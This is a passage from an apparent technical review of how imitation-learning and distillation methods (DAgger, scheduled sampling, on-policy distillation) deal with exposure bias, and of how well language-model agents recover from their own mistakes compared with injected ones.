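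Li and colleagues trained their students on 2,338 software tasks and tested them on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues:

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

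For the smaller student, the lead over on-policy distillation is modest, at about 18 issues, but the methods rank in the same order for both students.

Turn-level mixing helped most early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the smaller student solved 20 percent of a 100-issue subset with mixing and 13 percent with on-policy distillation. A weak student working alone soon reaches states where it makes no progress, and the teacher then ends up grading those.

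The teacher's grades may also become less reliable there. Thinking Machines Lab describes a student that treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from what came before. An agent that keeps refining `invoice.py` might escape penalties for the same reason, if its confident history makes further refinement predictable to the teacher. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) identifies a related problem, that early mistakes may lead to histories where the teacher is unreliable.

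Several methods address this by involving the teacher during the run. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) estimates how much the student and teacher disagree to decide whether to replace a student's turn before it takes effect. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) guides the student back towards situations familiar to the teacher. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the general problem as choosing a distribution of histories somewhere between the student's and the teacher's.

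When training an agent to recover from its mistakes, a teacher that steps in whenever the agent strays can give better labels, but the data then contain fewer histories in which a mistake has gone uncorrected for ten turns. The agent may well reach such histories in deployment, where nobody will step in.

### Separating better states from more data

Each DAgger round adds examples, so the learner might improve just because it has more data. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests this with a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. The robot succeeded in 66.7 percent of 511 test scenes when trained with 26,373 labels on the expert's states, and in 87.8 percent when trained with the same number of labels on the student's states. Increasing the expert data to 111,555 labels raised the success rate from 66.7 to only 78.8 percent,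 so the choice of states mattered more here than the amount of data.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a player in a first-person shooting game. The player, a small neural network that reads short sentences about enemy positions, learned from 300 games played by a scripted teacher. It chose the teacher's action in 98.4 percent of the teacher's states but in only 88.8 percent of the states it reached itself, so its error rate was seven times higher in its own games.

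Two rounds of DAgger improved the network's aim, but they also added 92,725 examples. Shin and colleagues therefore trained a control network on the same number of extra examples from the teacher's games. The control hit with 77.2 percent of its shots and the DAgger network with 84.8 percent, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

The network may have underfit, meaning it had not fully learned even the examples it trained on. After the first round of retraining, it matched only 74.0 percent of the labels from that round. DAgger also gave no measurable benefit in a second scene, where the scripted teacher played worse than the network that had learned from it.

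### What measurements of covariate shift can show

Lauffer and colleagues measured the distance between student and expert histories turn by turn. They ran each model 50 times on 10 tasks and used a text-embedding model to turn every partial history into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each turn, they fitted Gaussian distributions to samples of these lists and calculated the Fréchet distance,

|μ_S − μ_E|² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^½)

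where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the student (S) and the expert (E). The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Distances between different samples of the expert's own runs stayed low, so the growth was not just the result of runs spreading out over time.

This is good evidence that the two models' histories become less alike, but it doesn't show that the student's histories are harder to continue. The distance between embeddings may come from a chatty style, a different order of searches or a different but equally good solution. Lauffer notes that an agent can diverge from the expert without making any mistake. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter students diverged by similar amounts, although the smaller solves about 15 percent of SWE-bench Verified and the larger about 36 percent. If the distance mainly reflected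 harmful shift, we would expect a larger difference between them. A useful control would be to rewrite the expert's histories in the student's style without changing the actions, then measure how much distance this creates.

Shin and colleagues could count unfamiliar states directly because their state descriptions are short and built from a few standard parts. In the two DAgger rounds, 49.2 and 47.8 percent of the relevant descriptions from the network's own games did not occur in its training data, compared with 8.0 percent in held-out games by the teacher. We would learn little from an exact count for coding agents, since almost every long history is new, including the expert's.

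Agreement with the teacher is more informative about whether the learner knows what to do. But it can also fall because the states the learner reaches are inherently harder, with more close decisions between turning left and right. Some disagreements also matter more than others. In a later test, DAgger reduced the network's disagreement with the teacher from 22.7 to 14.9 percent on the network's own states. Yet across individual games, the correlation between the original network's disagreement and its loss of accuracy was only 0.24.

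Li and colleagues calculated the average reverse KL on histories that the student reached. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to 0.126. With both mixing methods, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial fall. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, but overfitting could also cause it if the student was getting worse on the teacher's histories as well. Measuring the divergence on both sets of histories, as Shin and colleagues did with agreement, would help distinguish the two explanations.

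A low reverse KL may also be misleading in a long run. *State-OPD* (2026) compares reverse KL across turns when the teacher grades the same student responses with and without the student's earlier reasoning in the history. With that reasoning included, the divergence fell in later turns, and removing it reversed the decline. The student's earlier reasoning was influencing the teacher's predictions, so the decline is poor evidence that the student was choosing better actions.

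### Recovery from replayed mistakes

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery directly, which none of these measurements does. It uses ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent carries out household tasks. A program with full knowledge of the game calculates the shortest way to finish from any situation. The paper calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or makes the task impossible.

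The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those failures contained a pivotal mistake. When He and colleagues replayed these runs from the first such mistake, the model succeeded 8 percent of the time. It succeeded 59 percent of the time when they replaced the mistake with the correct action, and 58 percent when they left the mistake in place but forced the correct action on the next two turns. Most of these mistakes were therefore repairable, but the model rarely repaired them by itself.

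Standard on-policy distillation taught it surprisingly little about making that repair. In this experiment the teacher was a copy of the model with extra information. Training reduced the median probability of the original mistake from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, but the correct action still had a probability below 1 percent at every one of these turns. The reason is that the student trains on actions it samples itself. If p is the probability of a useful action, w is its training signal and w̄ is the average signal over the student's actions, the expected push towards that action is

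p · (w − w̄)

With p = 0.001, even a strong signal has almost no effect.

PivotOPD, a method from He and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a teacher model to provide a better action at the mistake and further actions for the next turn or two. A frozen copy of the student receives each recovery action as a hint and writes a response that leads to that action. The student then trains to produce the response without the hint, however unlikely it was to choose that action before.

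In the recovery test, each of four policies continued from 8 replays of each of the 72 mistakes, within the original limit of 30 turns. The untrained model completed the task in 8.3 percent of replays, standard on-policy distillation in 20.3 percent and PivotOPD in 72.7 percent. A version trained to avoid mistakes but not to recover from them reached 45.8 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from playing better in general, while the recovery training adds another 27 percentage points.

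However, the untrained Qwen3-8B made all 72 mistakes, so they are its own errors but injected errors for the three trained policies, even though those policies started from the same weights. A trained policy may seldom make these mistakes and may make others that are harder to repair. He and colleagues also took the mistakes only from runs that the untrained model had failed. This makes that model look worse, because the test leaves out any mistake from which it had already recovered. The 72.7 percent is strong evidence that PivotOPD can repair the untrained model's mistakes, but it does not measure how often PivotOPD recovers from its own mistakes in use.

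After standard on-policy distillation, the model recovered from the replayed mistakes more than twice as often as the untrained model. But when each model played the 140 tasks itself, the distilled model failed 49 percent of them after a pivotal mistake, compared with 51 percent for the untrained model. These results are compatible because the share of such failures depends on how often a model makes pivotal mistakes as well as how often it recovers. To measure how often each policy recovers from its own pivotal mistakes, He and colleagues would need to label those mistakes in all its runs, including the successful ones, and count how often it still finished the task.

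## Exposure bias and scheduled sampling in text generation

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do after the learner makes a mistake, but researchers in text generation usually had only a collection of finished texts. When a language model writes, its history is the prompt plus everything written so far, called the prefix. Its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The environment only appends that token to the prefix, so a wrong word stays there for the rest of the text.

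### Teacher forcing

The standard way to train such a model is to go through a real text one token at a time. At each position the model reads the real text up to that point, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A wrong prediction doesn't carry over to the next position, where the model reads the real text again. Researchers call this teacher forcing and usually cite *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989) for it.

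*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning, with the writers of the training texts as the expert. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the resulting mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. They expected this to make errors accumulate quickly.

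### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed mixing the model's own tokens into the prefix during training:

1. Before each prediction, flip a weighted coin. With probability ε, the model reads the real previous token. Otherwise it reads a token that it has just generated for that position.
2. The model predicts the next token from this mixed prefix.
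3. The loss is −log of the probability it gave to the next token of the original text, whichever token it read.
4. Lower ε as training goes on.

The schedule starts near ε = 1 because an untrained model generates almost random tokens. Bengio and colleagues suggest a linear decay, an exponential one (ε = kⁱ, with k below 1) or an inverse sigmoid,

ε = k / (k + exp(i/k))

where i counts the batches of training examples so far. With k = 1,000, ε is still 0.98 after 3,000 batches, falls to 0.50 after about 6,900 and is 0.04 after 10,000.

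They tested the method on image captions, scoring each caption by its overlap with captions that people had written. On BLEU-4, one such measure, teacher forcing scored 28.8 and scheduled sampling 30.6. A model that read only its own tokens from the start of training scored 11.2. Results were about as bad when a single coin flip decided for a whole caption, instead of a new flip for each token, whether the model read its own tokens or the correct ones. Scheduled sampling also contributed to the team's winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition.

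One of their controls is an early comparison of injected errors with a model's own. They inserted random words from the vocabulary instead of the model's tokens, and the score was 29.2. This was an improvement of 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the model's own words. On a second measure, CIDEr, random words improved the score by 1.4 points and the model's own words by 2.6. The model's own errors were the better training material on both measures, but part of the benefit came simply from disturbing the prefix. Bengio and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

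### A target that no longer fits

The coin's weight ε plays the same role as the expert's share β in DAgger. But DAgger gets a new label from the expert, while scheduled sampling keeps the next token in the original text as the label. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" again.

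The same problem would be worse for a coding agent. Suppose a demonstrator opens `timezone.py`, corrects it, runs the tests and reports that the bug is fixed. If the agent instead edits `invoice.py` at the second step, scheduled sampling would still train it to run the tests and report success, whereas DAgger would train it to undo the edit.

Text generation researchers could not simply switch to DAgger, because working out the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. The equivalent is possible for some tasks, such as sentence parsing, where a procedure called a dynamic oracle defines the best next step from any partial parse, including a wrong one. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses the same idea for a system that searches for documents in several steps. The set of documents the system should find provides a correct label at every step, even after the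 system has retrieved a wrong document.

Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of labels for single tokens. Their method, MIXER, lets the model write by itself and rewards the finished text according to its overlap with a reference. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a model that started from random choices would almost never earn a useful reward, so they began with a teacher-forced model and gradually let it rely more on its own predictions.

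### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the mismatched target does more than add noise. Suppose 60 percent of the texts in a training set are "New York" and the other 40 percent are "Los Angeles". With enough data, a teacher-forced model learns that "York" always follows "New" and "Angeles" always follows "Los".

In scheduled sampling, the model sometimes reads a first word that it generated itself. That word has no connection with the text the target comes from. After a generated "New", the target is therefore "York" 60 percent of the time and "Angeles" 40 percent. If P is the true distribution and the model already produces first words at the right rates, the prediction with the lowest expected loss after a first word z is

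Q(x₂ | z) = ε · P(x₂ | z) + (1 − ε) · P(x₂)

where P(x₂) is how often the second word occurs in the training set as a whole. At ε = 0.5, the best probability for "York" after "New" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and after "Los" it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A model that has learned these probabilities generates the following texts:

| ε | New York | Los Angeles | New Angeles | Los York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
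| 1 (teacher forcing) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 28% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |

At ε = 0 the second word no longer depends on the first, and almost half of the output is nonsense. The training objective rewards these probabilities, so the method fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which words are common at each position. Such a model may well cope better with its own mistakes, but only by ignoring what it has written. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed an alternative to scheduled sampling, accepted the objection.

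Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling, though inconsistent, won a competition because training had stopped before it reached the optimum. The input probably helped too. A captioning model also receives the image, so every probability in the formula is conditional on that image. If the image alone determines each token, P(x₂ | z) equals P(x₂), and the model loses no information by ignoring the prefix.

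The speech recognition results of Bengio and colleagues fit this explanation. Their model labelled each short frame of a recording with a speech sound. The teacher-forced model got 15.0 percent of frames wrong when given the true previous labels and 46.0 percent wrong when given its own. A model that was always given its own previous labels during training got 34.6 and 35.8 percent wrong, respectively. Neighbouring frames usually have the same label, and Bengio and colleagues think the teacher-forced model relied too much on previous labels and too little on the sound. The other model learned to disregard its earlier labels, much as Huszár's argument predicts. This made it more accurate when both models had to use their own labels, because the recording contained the information needed to label each frame.

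An agent cannot safely do this, because its history is its main record of which files it has changed and what the test results were. It has to use the history while allowing for mistakes in it.

### Whether teacher forcing is at fault

These difficulties with scheduled sampling led some researchers to ask how serious exposure bias was. Schmidt (2019) argued in *Generalization in Generation* that teacher forcing follows directly from maximizing the probability of the real texts. That objective uses each token's probability given the real tokens before it, so it doesn't involve generated prefixes.

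He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that maximum-likelihood training minimises the KL divergence between the distribution of real texts and the model's own distribution. If the divergence reached zero, the model's prefixes would have the same distribution as real ones, and there would be no exposure bias. The mismatch matters only because real models learn imperfectly. Schmidt therefore describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by a measure that researchers seldom state but that isn't likelihood.

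He tested several remedies on a million sentences from books. With teacher forcing, the average loss per sentence was 47.65 on training sentences and 53.01 on new test sentences. When the model's own predictions replaced 1 percent of the words, the training loss rose to 48.08 and the test loss fell to 52.90. One would expect this pattern from regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages a model from memorising. In a second type of model, replacing 1 percent of the words lowered the test loss from 52.66 to 52.60, but replacing 10 percent raised it to 52.89.

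These differences are small, and test loss on real prefixes does not measure how well a model continues its own. Schmidt's results support the view that scheduled sampling helps partly through regularisation, but they do not establish how much damage a model's own prefixes do.

### Swapping the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, measured that damage by giving a model different prefixes and comparing what it wrote next. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of a large set of Wikipedia articles. Each test began with 20 tokens of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens from either the article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations should be clearly better after real prefixes, and the advantage should grow with prefix length.

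Continuations were almost equally good after real prefixes and after the model's own. The ratio of the BLEU score after real prefixes to the score after the model's own was between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length. Human raters scored the quality of continuations after 60-token prefixes at 3.61 out of 5 for real prefixes and 3.59 for the model's own. How well continuations fitted their context differed by about 3 percent, though a worse prefix is also harder to fit.

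A second measure is closer to the theory of imitation learning:

average error in next-word probabilities on the model's own prefixes / average error on real prefixes

This ratio is e_own divided by e, with a distance between probability distributions instead of a count of mistakes. Calculating it requires the true probabilities, so the researchers treated a 16-layer model's probabilities as the true ones and trained a 4-layer model on text the larger model had generated. The ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with length.

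Artificial damage had a much larger effect. Shuffling the words of real prefixes raised the average error in next-word probabilities by almost 90 percent. Replacing 30 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10 percent. Anyone who tested only artificially damaged prefixes would have greatly overestimated the harm from the model's own text. But shuffled text has far more wrong with it than generated text, so the comparison does not show that an injected error is worse than a model's own error of the same size. Testing that would require matching the number and severity of the errors.

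The loss of quality also shrank when the researchers let the model write some text past the damage before they began scoring. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it keeps errors from accumulating.

Self-recovery in this sense is much easier than recovery for an agent. After 120 random words, the model wrote a fairly normal sentence about the death of a party official. That is a success if the aim is fluent text, but an agent that switched from the billing program to some other sensible task would have failed. He, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored all previous words would pass their test easily.

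They also argue that serious exposure bias is unlikely under teacher forcing, because a model that overproduces a prefix has probably seen more examples of it and should predict better after it. The bias would be larger if the model predicted worse after the prefix it overproduces. For example, a model might begin with A 90 percent of the time when real texts begin with A or B equally often. If its next-word error is 0.4 after A and zero after B, its average error is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on its own prefixes and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on real ones, a ratio of 1.8. The argument works for short prefixes that occur many times in training, but it is less convincing for long ones, which are nearly all new to the model.

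### Hallucination on unfamiliar subjects

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found a larger effect in translation. They trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on legal and computing texts, film subtitles and the Koran. The models often produced fluent English unrelated to the source. One translated a short German sentence meaning "We found him" as "Do not pass it".

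"On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation" compared teacher forcing with minimum risk training, in which the model generates several complete translations and learns to favour those that overlap more with a reference. Bilingual evaluators judged 500 translations from each system. In domains the models had not been trained on, minimum risk training reduced the share of hallucinations from 35 to 29 percent in one version of the model and from 33 to 26 percent in another. On medical text, the training domain, teacher-forced models hallucinated in only 1 to 2 percent of translations, and minimum risk training brought no consistent gain in BLEU.

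To find out why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the teacher-forced model gave to each token of a correct translation and of a random medical sentence. In the unfamiliar domains, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had begun a hallucination, the German source sentence did little to correct it. The model also relied too much on its prefix on medical text, but it seldom got the opening words wrong there. In the two-state model of recovery, the chance of return is low in both cases, and the medical translations do well because e is small.

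However, the experiment does not isolate exposure bias. Minimum risk training changes the prefixes used in training, but it also replaces the loss on single tokens with a score for the whole sentence, and either change could have reduced hallucinations.

### Measuring accumulated error

Arora and colleagues returned to the bounds from imitation learning. Here ε is the average loss per token on real text, so the total loss over T generated tokens should be about Tε if errors don't accumulate and up to T²ε in the worst case. They had GPT-2 (117 million parameters) continue 50-token openings of Wikipedia articles to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used the probabilities from a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the correct ones.

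The total loss grew faster than in proportion to length, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. They also calculated the excess over Tε for several ways of choosing tokens:

| How GPT-2 chose tokens | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the 5 most probable texts) | 70% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% |
| Sampling with extra randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% |

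The rows use the same network but different policies. GPT-2 repeated the same sentence over and over when it always took the most probable token. Extra randomness seems to have prevented these loops, even though it also produces more unlikely words.

"Nearly quadratic" describes the shape of the curve, and the amounts are far below the worst case. If the 61 percent applies to 500 tokens, the total loss is 805 times the average loss per token. It would be 500 times without accumulation and 250,000 times in the worst case. (Strictly, the worst-case bound requires a cost of at most 1 per step, and this loss can exceed 1.)

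Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, is a poor guide to how much errors accumulate. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with average loss per token on real text, but at only 0.40 with average loss on text GPT-2 had generated.

Ordinary sampling has an excess of 39 percent here, while He, Zhang and colleagues found at most 3 percent. Length explains part of the difference. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so 39 percent at 500 tokens would be about 8 percent at 100. The choice of model may explain much of the rest. GPT-2 had no special training on these articles, while the model that supplied the right probabilities did. A long real prefix gives GPT-2 a continuing example of an encyclopedia article. Without one, its text may drift towards the style of other web pages, which would count as error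 even if the text were good. Both studies also measure error against another language model, which may be unreliable on strange text.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning since then

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards, so their percentages do not carry over to current models. Developers still use teacher forcing to pretrain models on text and to fine-tune them on demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) still lists exposure bias among the problems of fine-tuning, which treats every earlier step in a demonstration as correct. *GRAFT* (2026), which trains models to plan sequences of tool calls, gives the example of choosing a wrong tool early on, which leads to further errors.

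Pretraining probably narrows the gap between training and generation in two ways. Larger models make fewer mistakes per token, and the web contains arguments, bug reports and corrections, so some training prefixes now include people's errors and how they responded to them.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for exposure bias in a current 4-billion-parameter model that learns reasoning from a larger teacher. It compared the model's next-token probabilities after the model's own reasoning and after the teacher's, and found that the two diverged more as the text grew longer. This is weak evidence that exposure bias does harm, because two correct solutions worded differently also lead to different next tokens.

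One method fixes the mismatched target of scheduled sampling. When the student strays too far, the teacher goes back to the last sound step and writes a correct continuation from there. The training example contains the student's faulty steps, a transition and then the teacher's correction, so the student learns a continuation that fits its own mistake. The method improved reasoning scores by about 3 percent on average.

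Reinforcement learning, which MIXER used in 2015, also removes the mismatched target, because it rewards the model's own attempts instead of training it to copy an original token. But a model trained mainly on its own text may be worse at continuing other text. He, Zhang and colleagues saw a small case of this in ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. Its next-word probabilities were mostly more accurate after its own prefixes than after real ones, though its output was still worse overall than that of a teacher-forced model. An error written by an experimenter could therefore be less familiar to an agent trained heavily with reinforcement learning than one of the agent's own errors.

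## Why a model's own errors and injected errors form different distributions

A mistake depends on the situation an agent has reached and on the step it takes there. Let s be the history just before the mistake and w the wrong step. Among all the mistakes an agent makes, this one has the probability

P_own(s, w) = d_π(s) · π(w | s) / ē

Here d_π(s) is how often the agent reaches s, π(w | s) is the chance that it then takes the wrong step w, and ē is its average error rate, which scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For an injected error, the corresponding product is

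P_injected(s, w) = q(s) · g(w | s)

where q is the experimenter's rule for choosing where to insert a mistake and g is the rule for choosing the mistake.

An experimenter may replace both of the agent's factors or only one. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which trains agents on expert demonstrations, replaces both in one of its variants. That variant picks a random step in an expert's run and inserts a wrong tool call and its result before that step. An experimenter could instead stop the agent's own runs at random turns and insert mistakes there, so that the histories come from d_π. Even then the histories would have the wrong frequencies, because an agent makes more mistakes in some situations than others.

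### Where the errors fall

Suppose 90 percent of an agent's steps are familiar, meaning that its training covered similar situations, and 10 percent are unfamiliar:

| | Familiar steps | Unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all steps | 90% | 10% |
| Error rate | 1% | 30% |
| Recovery rate after an error | 90% | 20% |
| Share of errors injected at random steps | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the agent's own errors | 23% | 77% |

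Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. It makes 9 mistakes on the familiar steps and recovers from 90 percent of them, or about 8. It makes 30 mistakes on the unfamiliar steps and recovers from 20 percent of them, or 6. Overall, it recovers from 36 percent of its own mistakes. If someone injects mistakes at random steps instead, about 90 percent of them will fall on familiar steps, and the measured recovery rate will be 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20, or 83 percent.

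The agent responds to each situation the same way in both calculations, and the injected mistakes could even be word for word the ones it would have made at those steps. The whole gap comes from how often each situation appears in the two sets of errors.

More generally, if the experimenter picks the agent's steps uniformly and inserts mistakes typical of the agent at each one, then

own recovery rate = injected recovery rate + Cov(e, r) / ē

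where e and r are the error rate and recovery rate at each step, and Cov is their covariance over all the agent's steps. In the example the covariance is about −0.018 and ē is 0.039, so the correction is −47 percentage points. An injection test gives the right answer if e and r are uncorrelated. It underestimates recovery if the agent errs most often where errors are easy to fix, as it might if it were careless only about typos that the next test run exposes.

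The recovery rate in use can also fall when the agent gets better. If training cuts the error rate on familiar steps from 1 to 0.1 percent and changes nothing else, the agent makes fewer mistakes, but nearly all the remaining ones occur on unfamiliar steps. Its recovery rate drops from 36 to 22 percent, while the injection test still gives 83 percent.

Natural runs give some indirect support for a negative correlation. Three of the agents that Duan and colleagues studied worked on the same set of desktop and browser tasks. One made 588 errors in 304 runs and recovered from 46 percent of them. The other two made at most about half as many errors per run and recovered from 61 and 66 percent. However, this compares different agents, and the formula needs a correlation across the steps of a single agent. A weaker agent might err more and recover less at every step.

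### Which wrong step the agent takes

An experimenter may insert a step that the agent would almost never take at that point in the run. The inserted call in *Agentic-DPO* always uses a real tool from the task's toolset, so the injected errors never include invented tool names, even for an agent prone to inventing them. Asking a language model to write the mistakes doesn't reliably help. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the model often openly acknowledged its mistake or wrote an implausible one. Both are probably easier to notice than a plausible edit to `invoice.py`.

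Experimenters can fit g to the types of mistake a model makes, but Wu and colleagues matched these types closely and still saw correction drop sharply on natural errors. Injected errors may have the right mix of types but appear in the wrong contexts. For example, an agent might misread test results mainly when the output runs to hundreds of lines. An injector that inserts the right number of misread results but spreads them evenly will put many of them after three-line outputs, where rereading the output is enough to find the mistake.

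### What comes before and after it

Before an agent makes a mistaken edit to `invoice.py` on its own, it has usually searched for the word "date", opened the printing code and written a paragraph about why the bug must be there. These steps helped make the wrong edit likely, so a history containing the agent's own error includes them automatically. If an experimenter inserts the same edit after the agent has spent five turns reading `timezone.py`, the edit conflicts with those turns, which already point to the correct file. The experimenter can add a paragraph defending the edit, but the earlier searches still point to `timezone.py`.

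The steps after the mistake also differ. *ParaRecover* separates recent errors from those that have spread over several rounds. In the harder cases it builds by injection, the later errors are of random types. In a real run, later mistakes often share a cause with the first. An agent that believes the bug is in `invoice.py` may edit the file, write a test for the edit and then explain away a failure elsewhere. Each step makes the previous one look more reasonable, which randomly chosen errors need not do.

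The longer an agent's own mistake has gone uncorrected, the less likely the agent also is to fix it at the next step, because the mistakes it fixes easily are mostly gone by then. Suppose half of its mistakes have a 50 percent chance of being fixed at each step and the other half have a 2 percent chance. Immediately after a mistake, the average chance of a fix at the next step is 26 percent. Among mistakes still uncorrected five steps later, 97 percent are the kind with a 2 percent chance, and the average is below 4 percent. If an experimenter injects the original mix and writes five more steps that ignore each mistake before handing over control, half of the mistakes will still be of each kind. The injected mistakes appear as old as the natural ones, but far more of them are mistakes the agent would already have fixed.

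### Whether the environment matches the record

He and colleagues checked that each replay of their household game had reached the recorded state before letting a model continue. *Agentic-DPO* changes only the messages, on the grounds that the correct next action is the same with or without the inserted mistake. That is reasonable for a mistaken lookup, which changes nothing, but after a wrong edit the agent has a change to undo.

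If the record includes an edit to `invoice.py` that never happened on disk, an agent that opens the file finds nothing to repair. It might then count as having recovered without doing any work, or it might waste several turns on the contradiction. In either case, we learn little about how it handles a real edit.

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents, tested the record and the environment separately. Letta collected failed attempts by the small model gpt-4o-mini at tasks in a computer terminal and had other models take over. In one version, the new model got only the environment left by the failed attempt. In the others, it also got a summary of the earlier actions or the full list. Performance fell with the environment alone, fell further with the summary and was worst with the full list. So a test that reproduces only the files, or only the messages,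 probably leaves out part of the difficulty.

The models averaged 26.3 percent on the original tasks and 11.2 percent on Recovery-Bench. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, since Letta kept only those that gpt-4o-mini had failed. The comparison between the three versions is better evidence, because they all start from failed attempts.

### The cause of the mistake is still there

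The agent may have edited `invoice.py` because it falsely believes that the printing code converts time zones, or because it cannot follow the code in `timezone.py`. Whichever it was, the same problem remains when the agent has to notice its mistake, and this is the main reason to expect an agent to recover poorly in situations where it often errs.

A model that samples its words at random will occasionally make a mistake by picking an unlikely one, and it would probably choose correctly on a second attempt. Mistakes with a lasting cause tend to recur, so one way to tell the two kinds apart is to let the model try again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models that answer questions about medical images. When a model had given a wrong answer and then answered the question again without seeing its first answer, the new answer repeated the error or was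 compatible with it in 79 percent of cases. In He and colleagues' household game, the untrained model was usually almost certain to repeat its original mistakes, so few of those were accidents of sampling either.

The same cause can also keep a model from catching its own errors. Jin and colleagues asked each of six models to judge wrong answers from all six in a fresh context. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Because the models weren't told which model had produced each answer, the most likely explanation is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer also made that answer look right. Familiar wording may have contributed.

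*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Accuracy improved least when a model filtered its own solutions and most when a model from a different family filtered them. The benefit was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. But persistence may not fully explain this. Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96 percent of their solutions, so the errors left for a second check had often survived a first one.

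*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presented models with their own earlier errors in a user's message, and they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The test included only errors that the models had failed to correct the first time. For this harder group, at least, presenting the error as someone else's seldom helped. *ReflectPO* (2026) also counts errors that the model corrected, but Qwen3-8B still recovered from only 18.7 percent of its erroneous steps in two sets of tool-use tasks.

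Persistence is a property of the model, so it affects recovery from injected errors too. If an experimenter writes the same wrong edit into the same history, the false belief about `invoice.py` is just as much of an obstacle. Persistence lowers recovery from the agent's own errors more because those errors cluster where its beliefs are false, while most randomly placed errors land where its beliefs are true.

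### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Acting on a guess can also strengthen a false belief. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model is trained on recordings that leave out what the expert knew. It correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

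When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The true chance is one half, because the model's choice is not evidence about the prize, as the choice of an expert who knew where it was would be.

If θ is the hidden fact and a is the action, the model updates its belief by

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

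when it should leave the belief unchanged:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) means that the action was set without knowledge of θ. Later observations should still change the belief, since the agent can learn from the effects of its actions.

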